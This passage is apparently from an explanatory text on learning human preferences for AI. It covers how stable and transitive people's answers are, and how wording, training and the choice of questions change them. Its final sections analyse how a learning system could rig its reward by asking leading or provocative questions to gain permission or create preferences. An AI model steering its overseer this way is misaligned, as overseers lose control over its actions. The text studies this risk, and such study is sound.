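A better response model would include what the overseer can see. The system could then treat approval of the covered ball as evidence about how the scene looked, not as proof that the overseer wanted the hand there. Lang and colleagues show that with an accurate model of the overseer's beliefs, the answers are sometimes but not always enough to recover the true values. If every clip comes from one camera and a real grasp looks just like a fake one, the system can't learn from comparisons between the clips whether the overseer cares about the difference. A second camera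 would help, as would a longer clip in which the hand has to lift the ball.

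## Whether people's answers stay the same and fit together

An overseer who sees everything and understands the question may still answer it differently next week. Their answers may also conflict, so that no single set of preferences explains them all. To find out how often either happens, researchers have to ask the same people many questions and repeat some of them.

### The kidney-allocation surveys

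The most detailed evidence comes from Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In two online studies, they asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each participant completed up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. In Study One, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their child dependents, how much they drank and the serious crimes they had committed. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and weight.

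Six comparisons appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two, so a participant in Study Two could answer the same one 20 times. To hide the repetition, the researchers swapped the patients' sides and changed the order of the features. They expected nearly everyone to agree on three of the six and opinions to differ on the other three. Each session also had two attention checks, in which a transplant would shorten one patient's life. If a participant failed a check, the researchers discarded the whole session.

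Study One recruited 30 people and Study Two recruited 82, but the analysis included only those who answered at least 300 questions, which left 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two. People who answer that many questions may be more careful than average.

*Response stability* is the share of repetitions in which a person gives their more frequent answer. It can't fall below 50%, and someone who tossed a coin for all 20 answers would score 59% on average. The table shows the results of Study Two, except those for working hours and weight.

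| Years gained (A / B) | Elderly dependents (A / B) | Years waiting (A / B) | Answers for A | Average stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 5 | 2 / 0 | 5 / 3 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 20 / 10 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 7 | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| 25 / 20 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 7 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| 10 / 20 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 3 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| 5 / 10 | 0 / 2 | 7 / 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Only 5 of the 52 people always gave the same answer to each of the six comparisons. On each of the three controversial ones, between 15 and 23 people never changed their answer, while three or four had a stability of 50% to 60%, little better than chance. These counts are approximate because the rows of the table they come from add up to 55 people rather than 52.

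In Study One, stability was 95%, 94% and 90% on the comparisons meant to be controversial, but only the last one really divided people. On each of the other two, about 92% of answers favored the same patient. Instability on controversial comparisons is around 10% to 18% according to the paper's abstract, but 10% to 14% in its tables for the four comparisons that divided people.

People change their answers from one occasion to the next more often than these percentages suggest. Someone who chooses patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable, but two of those ten answers picked at random differ 36% of the time. Judging by the averages and the spread between people, two answers from the same person to a controversial comparison in Study Two would differ about 20% of the time.

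### What makes an answer unstable

Haste is an unlikely cause of the instability, because slower answers in Study Two were no more stable. Stability across the six comparisons was 93.1% for all answers and 92.1% for those that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial comparisons, people took longer when they went against their usual choice. In one case, these answers averaged 13.7 seconds and the usual ones 9.1. Mouse slips are also unlikely, because participants in Study Two had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

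The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either. In one of the uncontroversial comparisons, the patients differed in all five features, as in the controversial ones, and stability was still 99%.

Closeness explained more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers, which gave a weight $\beta_j$ for each feature *j*. They rescaled the weights to the same overall size for everyone, then calculated how far apart the two patients were in priority:

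$$\left|\sum_j \beta_j\,(x_j^A - x_j^B)\right|$$

where $x_j^A$ is patient A's value on feature *j*. On the controversial comparisons, participants were less stable when this difference was small (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the difference). The relationship remained after the researchers allowed for some people being more stable than others in general.

Some of this correlation comes from how the weights are fitted. They are based partly on the repeated answers, so a participant who keeps switching between two patients pulls the weights towards a tie. The effect is probably small, since each repeated comparison supplied at most 20 of a participant's 600 answers. Boerstler and colleagues also stress that they have no causal evidence, which would require an experiment that deliberately varies closeness.

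Someone who changes their answer to a close call hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A person who gives two patients equal priority can pick a different one each time and still have stable preferences. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients themselves care who is chosen, so a system that learns from such answers should at least record that the choice was nearly a tie.

### Models of single sessions

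The other comparisons in each session also give evidence about whether people change how they decide. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's answers and used it to predict the participant's choice in every possible comparison, 5.76 million of them in Study Two. If a participant decides the same way every day, the predictions from different days' models should mostly match.

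The models wouldn't agree completely, though, because 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's preferences exactly, and most of the comparisons changed from session to session. To measure this effect, the researchers invented a respondent who always follows the same list of priorities. In Study Two, this respondent chose whoever had waited longer and broke ties by elderly dependents, then by years gained, and so on. The researchers applied these rules to the comparisons that the real participants had seen and trained models on the results. The table shows how often the random forest models, which combine many decision trees, agreed on average.

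| Models compared | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Artificial respondent, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people, all their sessions | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Comparison with the artificial respondent shows that more than half of the 20% disagreement in Study Two would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine percentage points as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

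A person with fixed weights who sometimes errs on close calls would also produce models that agree less than 89% of the time. The artificial respondent never errs, so a fairer baseline would have fixed weights but give answers only as stable as the participants'. Study Two could also have provided a more direct test, because each repeated comparison appeared twice per session. If people's weights drift from day to day, two answers to the same comparison should match more often within a session than across sessions. The paper doesn't report whether they do.

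A shift in weights is more plausible for some people than for others. Agreement between a participant's sessions ranged from 63% to 90%. The artificial respondent's highest agreement was about the same, but its agreement never fell below 82%.

People agreed with themselves only about six points more than with each other, which surprised Boerstler and colleagues. The real difference is probably larger. The models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, up to ten times as many answers as the models used to compare people with themselves, and models trained on more data are less noisy and so tend to agree more.

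### What unstable answers mean for a learning system

A constant error rate describes these answers poorly. Average stability over the six comparisons in Study Two was 93%, so a system that assumed a constant rate would give every answer a 7% chance of being wrong and treat it as evidence with odds of 13 to 1. That would overstate the evidence from the controversial comparisons, which is worth only about 6 to 1, and understate the evidence from the uncontroversial ones, which is worth 99 to 1 or more. Bradley-Terry is more accurate because it predicts more errors when the options are close in value. The system still has to learn how reliable each person is, since some people never changed their answer to a comparison on which others kept changing theirs.

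Stability also does not rule out persistent errors. A participant who misreads "years waiting" as "years left to live" could be 100% stable and still answer wrongly every time.

The most useful questions for active selection tend to get the least stable answers. Boerstler and colleagues point out that hard comparisons reveal the most about a person's decision boundary. A rule that looks for questions near that boundary will keep asking them. An answer with a 14% chance of being wrong carries at most 0.42 bits of information, compared with 0.92 bits at 1%. Asking only easy questions would teach the system little, because it could already predict almost all of the answers. In simulations that drew on these surveys, Keswani and colleagues found that active selection could lose its advantage when preferences shifted or varied too much.

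Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and their answers vary independently, the majority of three answers will match their usual one 95% of the time. If the rate is close to 50%, repetition mostly shows that the person has no settled preference, which is worth knowing before a system acts on their behalf.

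### Repeated judgments about other questions

People's answers about kidney allocation aren't unusually unstable. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. For each dilemma, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. They changed 49% of their ratings, and 14% of ratings moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. The rate of these reversals ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, and the reversals were substantial, averaging 3.6 points.

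The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66, the same as in an earlier study of such dilemmas. Questionnaires about general moral principles have produced similar correlations, which suggests that people change their answers for reasons other than the difficulty of the dilemmas.

There is much less evidence about the comparisons that developers use to train chatbots. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to one of their own past ChatGPT queries. A language model had written one response with access to personal information about them and the other without it. Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, or 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

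With so few answers, the gap between 74% and 59% could be due to chance, though it fits the finding that close calls are less stable. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Because of these results, the researchers tested their reward model only on the 291 pairs where people had called one response "much better", out of 673 where they had preferred one. This makes the data more reliable, but the model's 73% accuracy applies only to strong preferences.

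### Whether people add up features

Most of the models so far assume that people multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about how they would allocate kidneys. The participants explained their reasoning on three comparisons, including two from the kidney surveys in which many people had changed their answers.

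Many said that giving each feature a weight was the closest description of what they did, although they couldn't say what the weights were. Their explanations often didn't fit a weighted sum:

- Ten people used thresholds or otherwise didn't value a feature in proportion to its amount. For some, it mattered whether a patient had any dependents, but not how many.
- Some gave a feature more or less importance depending on another one. Two counted children only if the children, or the patient, were young.
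- Some had a strict order of priorities. One looked at years of life first, and at dependents only if the years were close.

Four of the 20 people changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while they were explaining their reasons. One said working hours shouldn't matter, then started treating them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision.

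People's descriptions of their own reasoning may be inaccurate, so it helps to check them against the choices people make. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) did this with answers from 15 participants in Study One and 40 in Study Two. Its model transforms each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "any", and then adds up the results. One feature can also change how the model treats the others. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted answers it hadn't been trained on.

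| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Transformed features, then a sum | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The weighted sum did clearly worse than the more complicated model for simulated people, who followed rules like those from the interviews, but almost as well for real participants. The real participants may follow such rules less strictly than the interviews suggest, or most of the comparisons may have had an obvious answer under either model.

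A model can predict people's choices well and still be wrong about the reasons for them. For one participant in Study One, Cousins and colleagues' model was 78% accurate and the weighted sum was 76% accurate. Only Cousins and colleagues' model captured that one dependent counted almost as much as two, and that extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. A system that used the weighted sum to allocate kidneys for this person would give too much weight to a second dependent. This error might be rare in a survey of random pairs but common in a hospital where most patients have children.

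### Cycles

Any model that gives each option a single value implies *transitivity*, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If they choose C over A instead, their three choices form a *cycle*, and no set of values can reproduce all of them.

A strict order of priorities can lead to cycles. Suppose an overseer picks whoever would gain more years of life, unless the difference is less than five years, in which case they pick whoever has more dependents. Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents, B would gain 14 and has one, and C would gain 18 and has none. The overseer chooses A over B and B over C because each pair differs by only four years, but chooses C over A because C would gain eight more years.

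In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people made cyclical choices between gambles, and attributed this to a rule of the same kind. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober later reanalyzed his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and concluded that unambiguous evidence of cyclical preferences in individuals was lacking. *Risky decision making* lists several later experiments that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

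It is hard to tell whether people's preferences are transitive because their answers vary. If someone tosses a coin for each of the three comparisons among three options, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. A person with no preferences would therefore look transitive 75% of the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that other random ways of choosing also produce few cycles, so a low number of cycles doesn't prove that people have stable preferences and make occasional mistakes.

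Researchers therefore often look at how frequently a person makes each choice. *Weak stochastic transitivity* means that if someone chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. Bradley-Terry implies this condition, but a person can violate it without ever having cyclical preferences. Suppose an overseer ranks the options A-B-C on a third of days, B-C-A on another third and C-A-B on the rest. They choose A over B two thirds of the time and B over C two thirds of the time, but A over C only a third of the time.

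The choice probabilities can sometimes rule out the explanation that the overseer is switching between rankings. Every ranking of three options agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If the overseer is only switching between rankings, the probabilities of these three choices must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. In the example they add up to exactly 2, so switching could explain them. If each probability were 80%, the sum would be 2.4, and switching couldn't explain it. The distinction matters because a system can handle switching by tracking how the preferences change, but it can't represent a real cycle with a single value per option.

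Most statistical tests start from the assumption that choices are transitive and look for evidence against it. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to find such evidence doesn't show that the assumption is true. Toyoda's test starts from the opposite assumption, that transitivity fails, and looks for evidence against that. It needs a lot of data. For someone who picks the better option 70% of the time in each of three pairs, the formula requires about 26 answers per pair, or 78 in all, to confirm transitivity at the usual 5% level. The test can't be applied to the kidney surveys, because no three of the repeated comparisons involve the same three patients.

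### Cycles in preference data for language models

Most reward models for chatbots give each response a single score, so they can't represent cyclical preferences, as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains. How much this matters depends on how often people's judgments of responses are cyclical, and there is little data on that. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) mentions the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

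A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Nearly all of them come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the answer with the higher score counts as preferred. Ranking answers by score can never produce a cycle, whatever the individual voters think.

Jahan and colleagues did test for transitivity, but in language-model judges, not people. Fewer cycles don't always mean better judgments from these judges. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference*, asking the judge to reason before comparing responses made its choices more accurate but also more cyclical. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles in a model's repeated choices can come from a mixture of transitive rankings, as in the example of the overseer whose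 ranking changes from day to day.

Pooling answers from many people can have the same effect, because the majority may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every rater has transitive preferences. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about how raters differ, the chance of such a cycle among three responses is always above some fixed level. More responses make more separate groups of three, so the chance that at least one group forms a cycle approaches 100%. Such cycles are a problem for a chatbot that has to please everyone, but they aren't evidence that any single overseer has cyclical preferences.

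Active selection makes cycles in one person's answers harder to find. Once a system using Bradley-Terry has learned that the overseer prefers A to B and B to C, it predicts A over C with such high confidence that it selects a different comparison. To find out whether the overseer would choose A over C, the designer has to reserve some questions for comparisons that the system already predicts with high confidence.

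## How wording, training and the choice of questions change answers

People's answers depend partly on how a system asks and on what they think it will do with the answer. A designer can therefore try to make people answer the way the learning method assumes they do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in randomized experiments, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

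### Partial return and regret

Suppose an overseer compares two short clips of a delivery van that starts five moves from its destination. The van loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 point for each coin, which disappears once collected. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and ends the trip. In one clip, the van drives three moves the wrong way and collects two coins. In the other, it drives three moves towards the destination and collects nothing.

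The *partial return* of a clip is the sum of the rewards in it. *Regret* is the amount by which the van's moves reduce the best total it could have achieved. If chance plays no part,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

where *V*\* is the highest total reward available from a position. From the start, the best total is 50 − 5 = 45.

| | Wrong way, two coins | Towards the destination |
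|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −3 |
| Best reward available afterwards | 42 | 48 |
| Best possible total | 41 | 45 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Partial return favors the van with the coins, and regret favors the one that drove sensibly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, partial return predicts that the overseer will choose the van with the coins 88% of the time, and regret predicts 2%.

Christiano and colleagues assumed partial return when they trained robots and Atari-playing agents, and most later work does the same. If the overseer actually judges by regret, a system built on that assumption misinterprets the answers. When the overseer chooses the clip without coins, the system may infer that the overseer dislikes coins.

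### Showing, training and rewording

Participants first learned the rewards of a delivery game by playing it, so the researchers knew the true reward function. They then compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. Each experiment had a control group and groups that the researchers tried to steer towards one rule. The table gives the share of answers that match those of someone applying the target rule without error.

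| What the researchers changed | Target rule | People (steered, control) | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showed the quantity on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Trained people to use the rule | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Trained people to use the rule | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
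| Trained people, then switched games | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Trained people, then switched games | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In the first experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret. This changed many answers, even though nobody told participants to use the numbers. The experiment is only a proof of concept, because a system that could compute these numbers would already have the reward function, so there would be no need to ask people questions.

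In one experiment, participants learned to calculate partial return or regret, then practiced on pairs of clips with feedback. But the trained groups also got a different question from the control group. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while people trained in partial return had to say which path had the highest score so far, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from that of the question. It also isn't clear that the trained groups' answers are still preferences. People trained in partial return gave an average of 4.2 out of 7 when asked how often they agreed that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far. The average for the corresponding statement about regret was 6.3.

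When participants trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a game about a spaceship, only the partial return training carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue kept the regret training from doing so. People trained in regret found it harder to stay focused, though their average rating was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"). They also felt less able to work out regret. A simpler explanation, which the researchers also mention, is that there was little room to improve. The control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time, and training had only brought people to 75% in the original game.

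Rewording the question is the easiest change to make. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers about ten percentage points towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

In a further experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. A good decision could then end badly, so regret, which measures only the quality of the decision, could differ from *change in expected return*, which also depends on where the van ended up. Each group of ten people saw either a question written for one of these rules or the neutral question. Neither reworded question significantly changed how well answers fit the rule it was written for. But the question written for change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", made answers fit the Bradley-Terry version of the regret rule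 significantly better. The researchers had chosen the wordings by voting among themselves, and the result suggests that designers can't reliably predict how a new wording will affect answers.

### Untrained answers and discarded ones

Without any steering, people's answers fitted regret better than partial return, the most common assumption in this field, by 7 to 15 percentage points in all four experiments without tunnels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also state that untrained answers in the spaceship game fitted regret better than trained answers fitted partial return, but the accuracies, 73% and 86% respectively, don't support this.

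These results are less certain than the significance tests suggest because the groups were small. In the training and rewording experiments, the tests treat several hundred answers per group as separate observations, but only nine or ten people gave them. The researchers also removed and replaced many participants who misunderstood the game or answered carelessly, including 19 of 49 in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first rewording experiment. Of the 19, nine were in the control group, nine in the partial return group and only one in the regret group. The researchers checked participants after the training, so the training may have affected who passed.

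Participants could also answer "can't tell", and the researchers discarded those answers. Of 500 comparisons per group in the main training experiment, the control group gave this answer 27 times, the regret group 9 times and the partial return group 3 times. People with a formula can nearly always choose between two options. This makes the data tidier but loses the evidence that indecision provides about the overseer's values.

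Better-fitting answers didn't always lead to better behavior either. After people were trained in partial return, their answers fitted that rule much better, yet the reward functions learned from them often failed to produce near-optimal driving. The choice of clips probably caused this. If two clips have the same number of moves, adding 1 to the reward for every move raises both totals equally, so the answers can't show whether driving on is good or bad. If the learned reward for every move is positive, the van can collect more reward by driving on than by reaching its destination. Comparisons in which one clip ends early can settle this, but the randomly generated clips contained too few of the right kind. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached its destination early.

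### Yes-saying, order and unsure options

Some people tend to agree whatever the question, which survey researchers call *acquiescence*. Yes-no questions have this problem, and comparisons avoid it. The overseer described earlier says yes to 25% of questions whose true answer is no, and no to 5% of questions whose true answer is yes. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a yes gives odds of 3.8 to 1 that the true answer is yes, and a no gives odds of 15 to 1 that it is no. A system that assumes a 15% error rate in both directions uses odds of 5.7 to 1 for each, so it trusts the yes too much and the no too little.

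If the assistant asks "May I spend £300 without checking?", yes-saying raises the estimated spending limit, which is the dangerous direction. The same habit lowers the estimate if the question is "Should I check with you before spending £300?" Mixing the two forms would reveal the habit, because someone who says yes to both has contradicted themselves. If the assistant can use only one form, the second is safer because a thoughtless yes leads to caution. Repeating the same form doesn't help, because the error persists each time.

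People comparing two options may favor the one on the left or the one they see first, though a tendency to say yes can't affect their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomized the order of the clips. Before fitting a reward function, they also added a copy of each comparison with the clips and the answer swapped, so that the function couldn't learn a preference for one position.

The order of the questions matters too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research showing that the order in which people see information affects their choices. One explanation, *query theory*, holds that people reach a judgment by asking themselves a series of questions, and that the earlier questions produce more and richer reasons. For example, people typically want more money to sell an object than they would pay to buy it. According to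 the theory, this is because sellers first think of reasons to own the object, while buyers first think of reasons not to. When experimenters had people consider the reasons in the opposite order, the price gap shrank or disappeared.

An assistant could have the same effect without intending to. If it asks "Do you often run out of time to book travel?" and then "May I book trips for you?", the overseer already has reasons to say yes in mind when answering the second question. Researchers can cancel out such effects across a group by shuffling the order of the questions. Active selection makes this harder, because each question depends on the previous answers. A search for a spending limit by halving always starts with the same large amount (£513 in the earlier example), so every overseer sees that amount before judging smaller ones.

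When a question allows only yes or no, people without an opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option changed the distribution of answers dramatically. Suppose 40 of 100 overseers want an assistant to share their calendar with colleagues, 30 don't, and 30 have never thought about it. If the last group says yes to be agreeable, 70% appear to be in favor. For any one of those 30 people, a system that assumes a 10% error rate will assign 90% probability to a preference that doesn't exist. If overseers can answer "I don't know", the assistant can keep the calendar private until they have a view.

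### Preferences that form during questioning

Many psychologists think that people often work out a preference only when someone asks, whereas in the learning loop the overseer already has one and the answer reveals it, perhaps with some error. The best-known evidence for the psychologists' view is that equivalent questions get different answers. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the finding that people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". People may also choose A over B but give B the higher number when asked to rate each.

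On this view, someone with several considerations answers according to whichever ones come to mind. An overseer may care about both saving time and keeping control, and a question can bring either to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if the overseer chooses A in 75% of contexts, a system can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. They distinguish this from a *non-attitude*, where there is no preference behind the answer. In a classic study of public opinion by Philip Converse, many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

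Response stability can't fully separate these cases, because both produce answers that change, so Ghafouri and colleagues also look at what is being rated. If someone's ratings of a routine greeting vary wildly, the likely explanation is a non-attitude, since there is hardly anything to have a preference about. If their ratings of a chatbot's neutral reply on a controversial topic vary, they may be weighing real considerations differently each time. Consistency tests also can't detect when one person reads "helpful" as "informative" and another reads it as "emotionally supportive".

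Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, pushed ratings in particular directions instead of averaging out. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Excluding any group of raters will reverse some close judgments, so the 18.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how many would change if the same number of raters were removed at random. The researchers grant that comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse responses probably do reflect stable preferences. They worry about questions about values, where an overseer is least likely to have an answer ready.

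### Answers meant to teach

An overseer who knows that a system is learning may choose answers to teach it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, which is in effect a series of approval questions. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither player gets anything.

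In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 proposals that gave them between $1 and $6. Some of the proposals supposedly came from an AI and the others from people. The researchers told about half the participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected significantly more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group, but about as many of the fairer ones. A second experiment, with 335 people, added a group whose AI would only play against other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would meet themselves.

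Rejecting an unfair offer cost participants at most 15 cents, because they received only 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder. Some of the effect may have come from feeling watched, which the control group did not experience.

The change can outlast the training. The same researchers report five experiments with similar results in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). People who had trained an AI kept their new pattern of answers in a later session, even after being told that no AI would learn from those answers. If training forms a habit, an assistant can't find out how the overseer would normally answer just by announcing that it has stopped learning.

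It is less clear that people do this strategically. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the researchers didn't ask about motives, and one of them suggested that the situation may bring out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. A follow-up study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), supports this. Participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Those who would be making the proposals still rejected unfair offers, even though accepting them would have earned them more money immediately and also later, by teaching the AI to accept low offers.

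The result means that what a person would accept can differ from what they want an AI to learn. An assistant that negotiates for someone might turn down deals they would gladly have taken if it learns from the answers they gave as a teacher. An assistant that makes offers to other people might do better to learn from those answers, because they express how the overseer thinks it should behave. The designer has to decide which kind of answer the system should learn from and word the questions accordingly.

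### Steering by choice of question

If wording and order can change answers, a system that chooses its own questions may be able to influence the answers it gets. It has a reason to do so if it is also rewarded for satisfying whatever preferences it learns, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Succeeding as a banker brings a reward of 10, and succeeding as a doctor brings a reward of 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", so a child who wants the highest reward asks the mother. The child has then chosen the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

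Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if nothing the system does can change, on average, what it will end up wanting. More exactly, the expected reward function

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, \bar R(h)$$

must be the same for every way of acting π. Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations, and $\bar R(h)$ is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the probabilities the system gives them after that history. The same must hold from any point partway through. The child's process fails, since asking the mother leads to the banker's goal for certain and asking the father leads to the doctor's.

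A system with a riggable learning process can act in ways that are bad under every goal it is considering. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either goal, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. The system may also choose not to ask. In a simulated version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent had this information. Until it asked, however, the rules kept its goal at an even mixture of "banker" and "doctor". It therefore pursued the banker's reward without asking, which was worth 4.9 under that mixture but −0.1 under the goal the parents would have given it.

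An unriggable process can still be unsafe. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other. The chance of "banker" is then 50% whichever parent the agent asks, so the process is unriggable. In the simulation, the agent asked the father because he was closer. Its expected reward was 5.2, but the parents disagreed half the time, so if the mother's answer was the right one, its true average reward was 2.45.

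Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can't change, so that the answers are only evidence about those facts. If the parents always agree, asking either one meets this condition. Designers can make any process meet it by defining the goal as what the system would have learned under some fixed way of acting, such as always asking the mother, but they then have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process will almost always be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

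### Whether informative questions remove the incentive

One reply is that active selection already solves the problem. A leading question has a predictable answer, and a predictable answer carries little information, so a system that looks for the most informative question has no reason to ask it. Bayes' theorem also guarantees that the posterior, averaged over the possible answers, equals the prior:

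$$\sum_a P(a \mid q)\,P(h \mid q,a) = P(h)$$

where *h* is again a hypothesis about the preferences. A Bayesian system therefore can't expect any question to move its beliefs in a direction it has chosen.

For example, an assistant might think its overseer is equally likely to want to delegate travel bookings or to approve each one. It can ask "Should I book without checking?" or "Shall I save you time by handling the bookings?" Suppose people answer as follows.

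| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes if the overseer wants to delegate | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of yes if the overseer wants to approve | 10% | 85% |
| Chance of yes overall | 50% | 90% |
| Probability of "delegate" after a yes | 90% | 53% |
| Probability of "delegate" after a no | 10% | 25% |
| Average probability of "delegate" after the answer | 50% | 50% |
| Information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.02 bits |

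If the assistant knows these figures, the reply works. Neither question changes the average, so choosing between them satisfies Armstrong and colleagues' condition. The neutral question is also far more informative.

Now suppose the designers programmed the assistant to treat any yes as permission. The leading question raises the chance of permission from 50% to 90%, so the process is riggable. If the assistant scores 10 when it can book freely and 6 when it needs approval, it expects 8 from the neutral question and 9.6 from the leading one. A rule that picks questions by expected score, such as expected value of information, would choose the leading question. A rule that considers only how much information the answer is expected to give would still choose the neutral one, because its answer is harder to predict. The reply therefore depends on keeping the choice of questions separate from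 the reward for acting.

The choice of question also depends on the assistant's model of how people respond. If the assistant assumes that the 90% and 10% in the neutral column apply to both questions, the two look equally informative and it may pick the leading one by chance. If the overseer says yes, the assistant becomes 90% sure that the overseer wants to delegate, even though 85% of people who want to approve each booking would also have said yes. An overseer who wanted to approve each booking then loses that control, although the assistant had no incentive to mislead anyone.

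The problem is harder when the overseer has no settled preference. They answer a neutral question at random, so the answer gives no information about their lasting preference. Suppose the assistant could instead ask a long series of provocative questions that leaves half of such people firmly in favor of delegating and the other half firmly against. The assistant can't predict which way a given person will go, so the average stays at 50% and the process is unriggable. The final answer reveals the person's lasting preference exactly, which provides a full bit of information. A system that maximizes information would therefore provoke the overseer and learn a preference it had created.

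The stronger condition rules this out because the preference didn't exist before the questions began. But under that condition, the assistant has nothing to learn from an undecided overseer unless the designers define the goal as what the overseer would have concluded under some standard way of asking. Any such method brings some considerations to mind before others, so by choosing one, the designers partly decide what the overseer will turn out to want.
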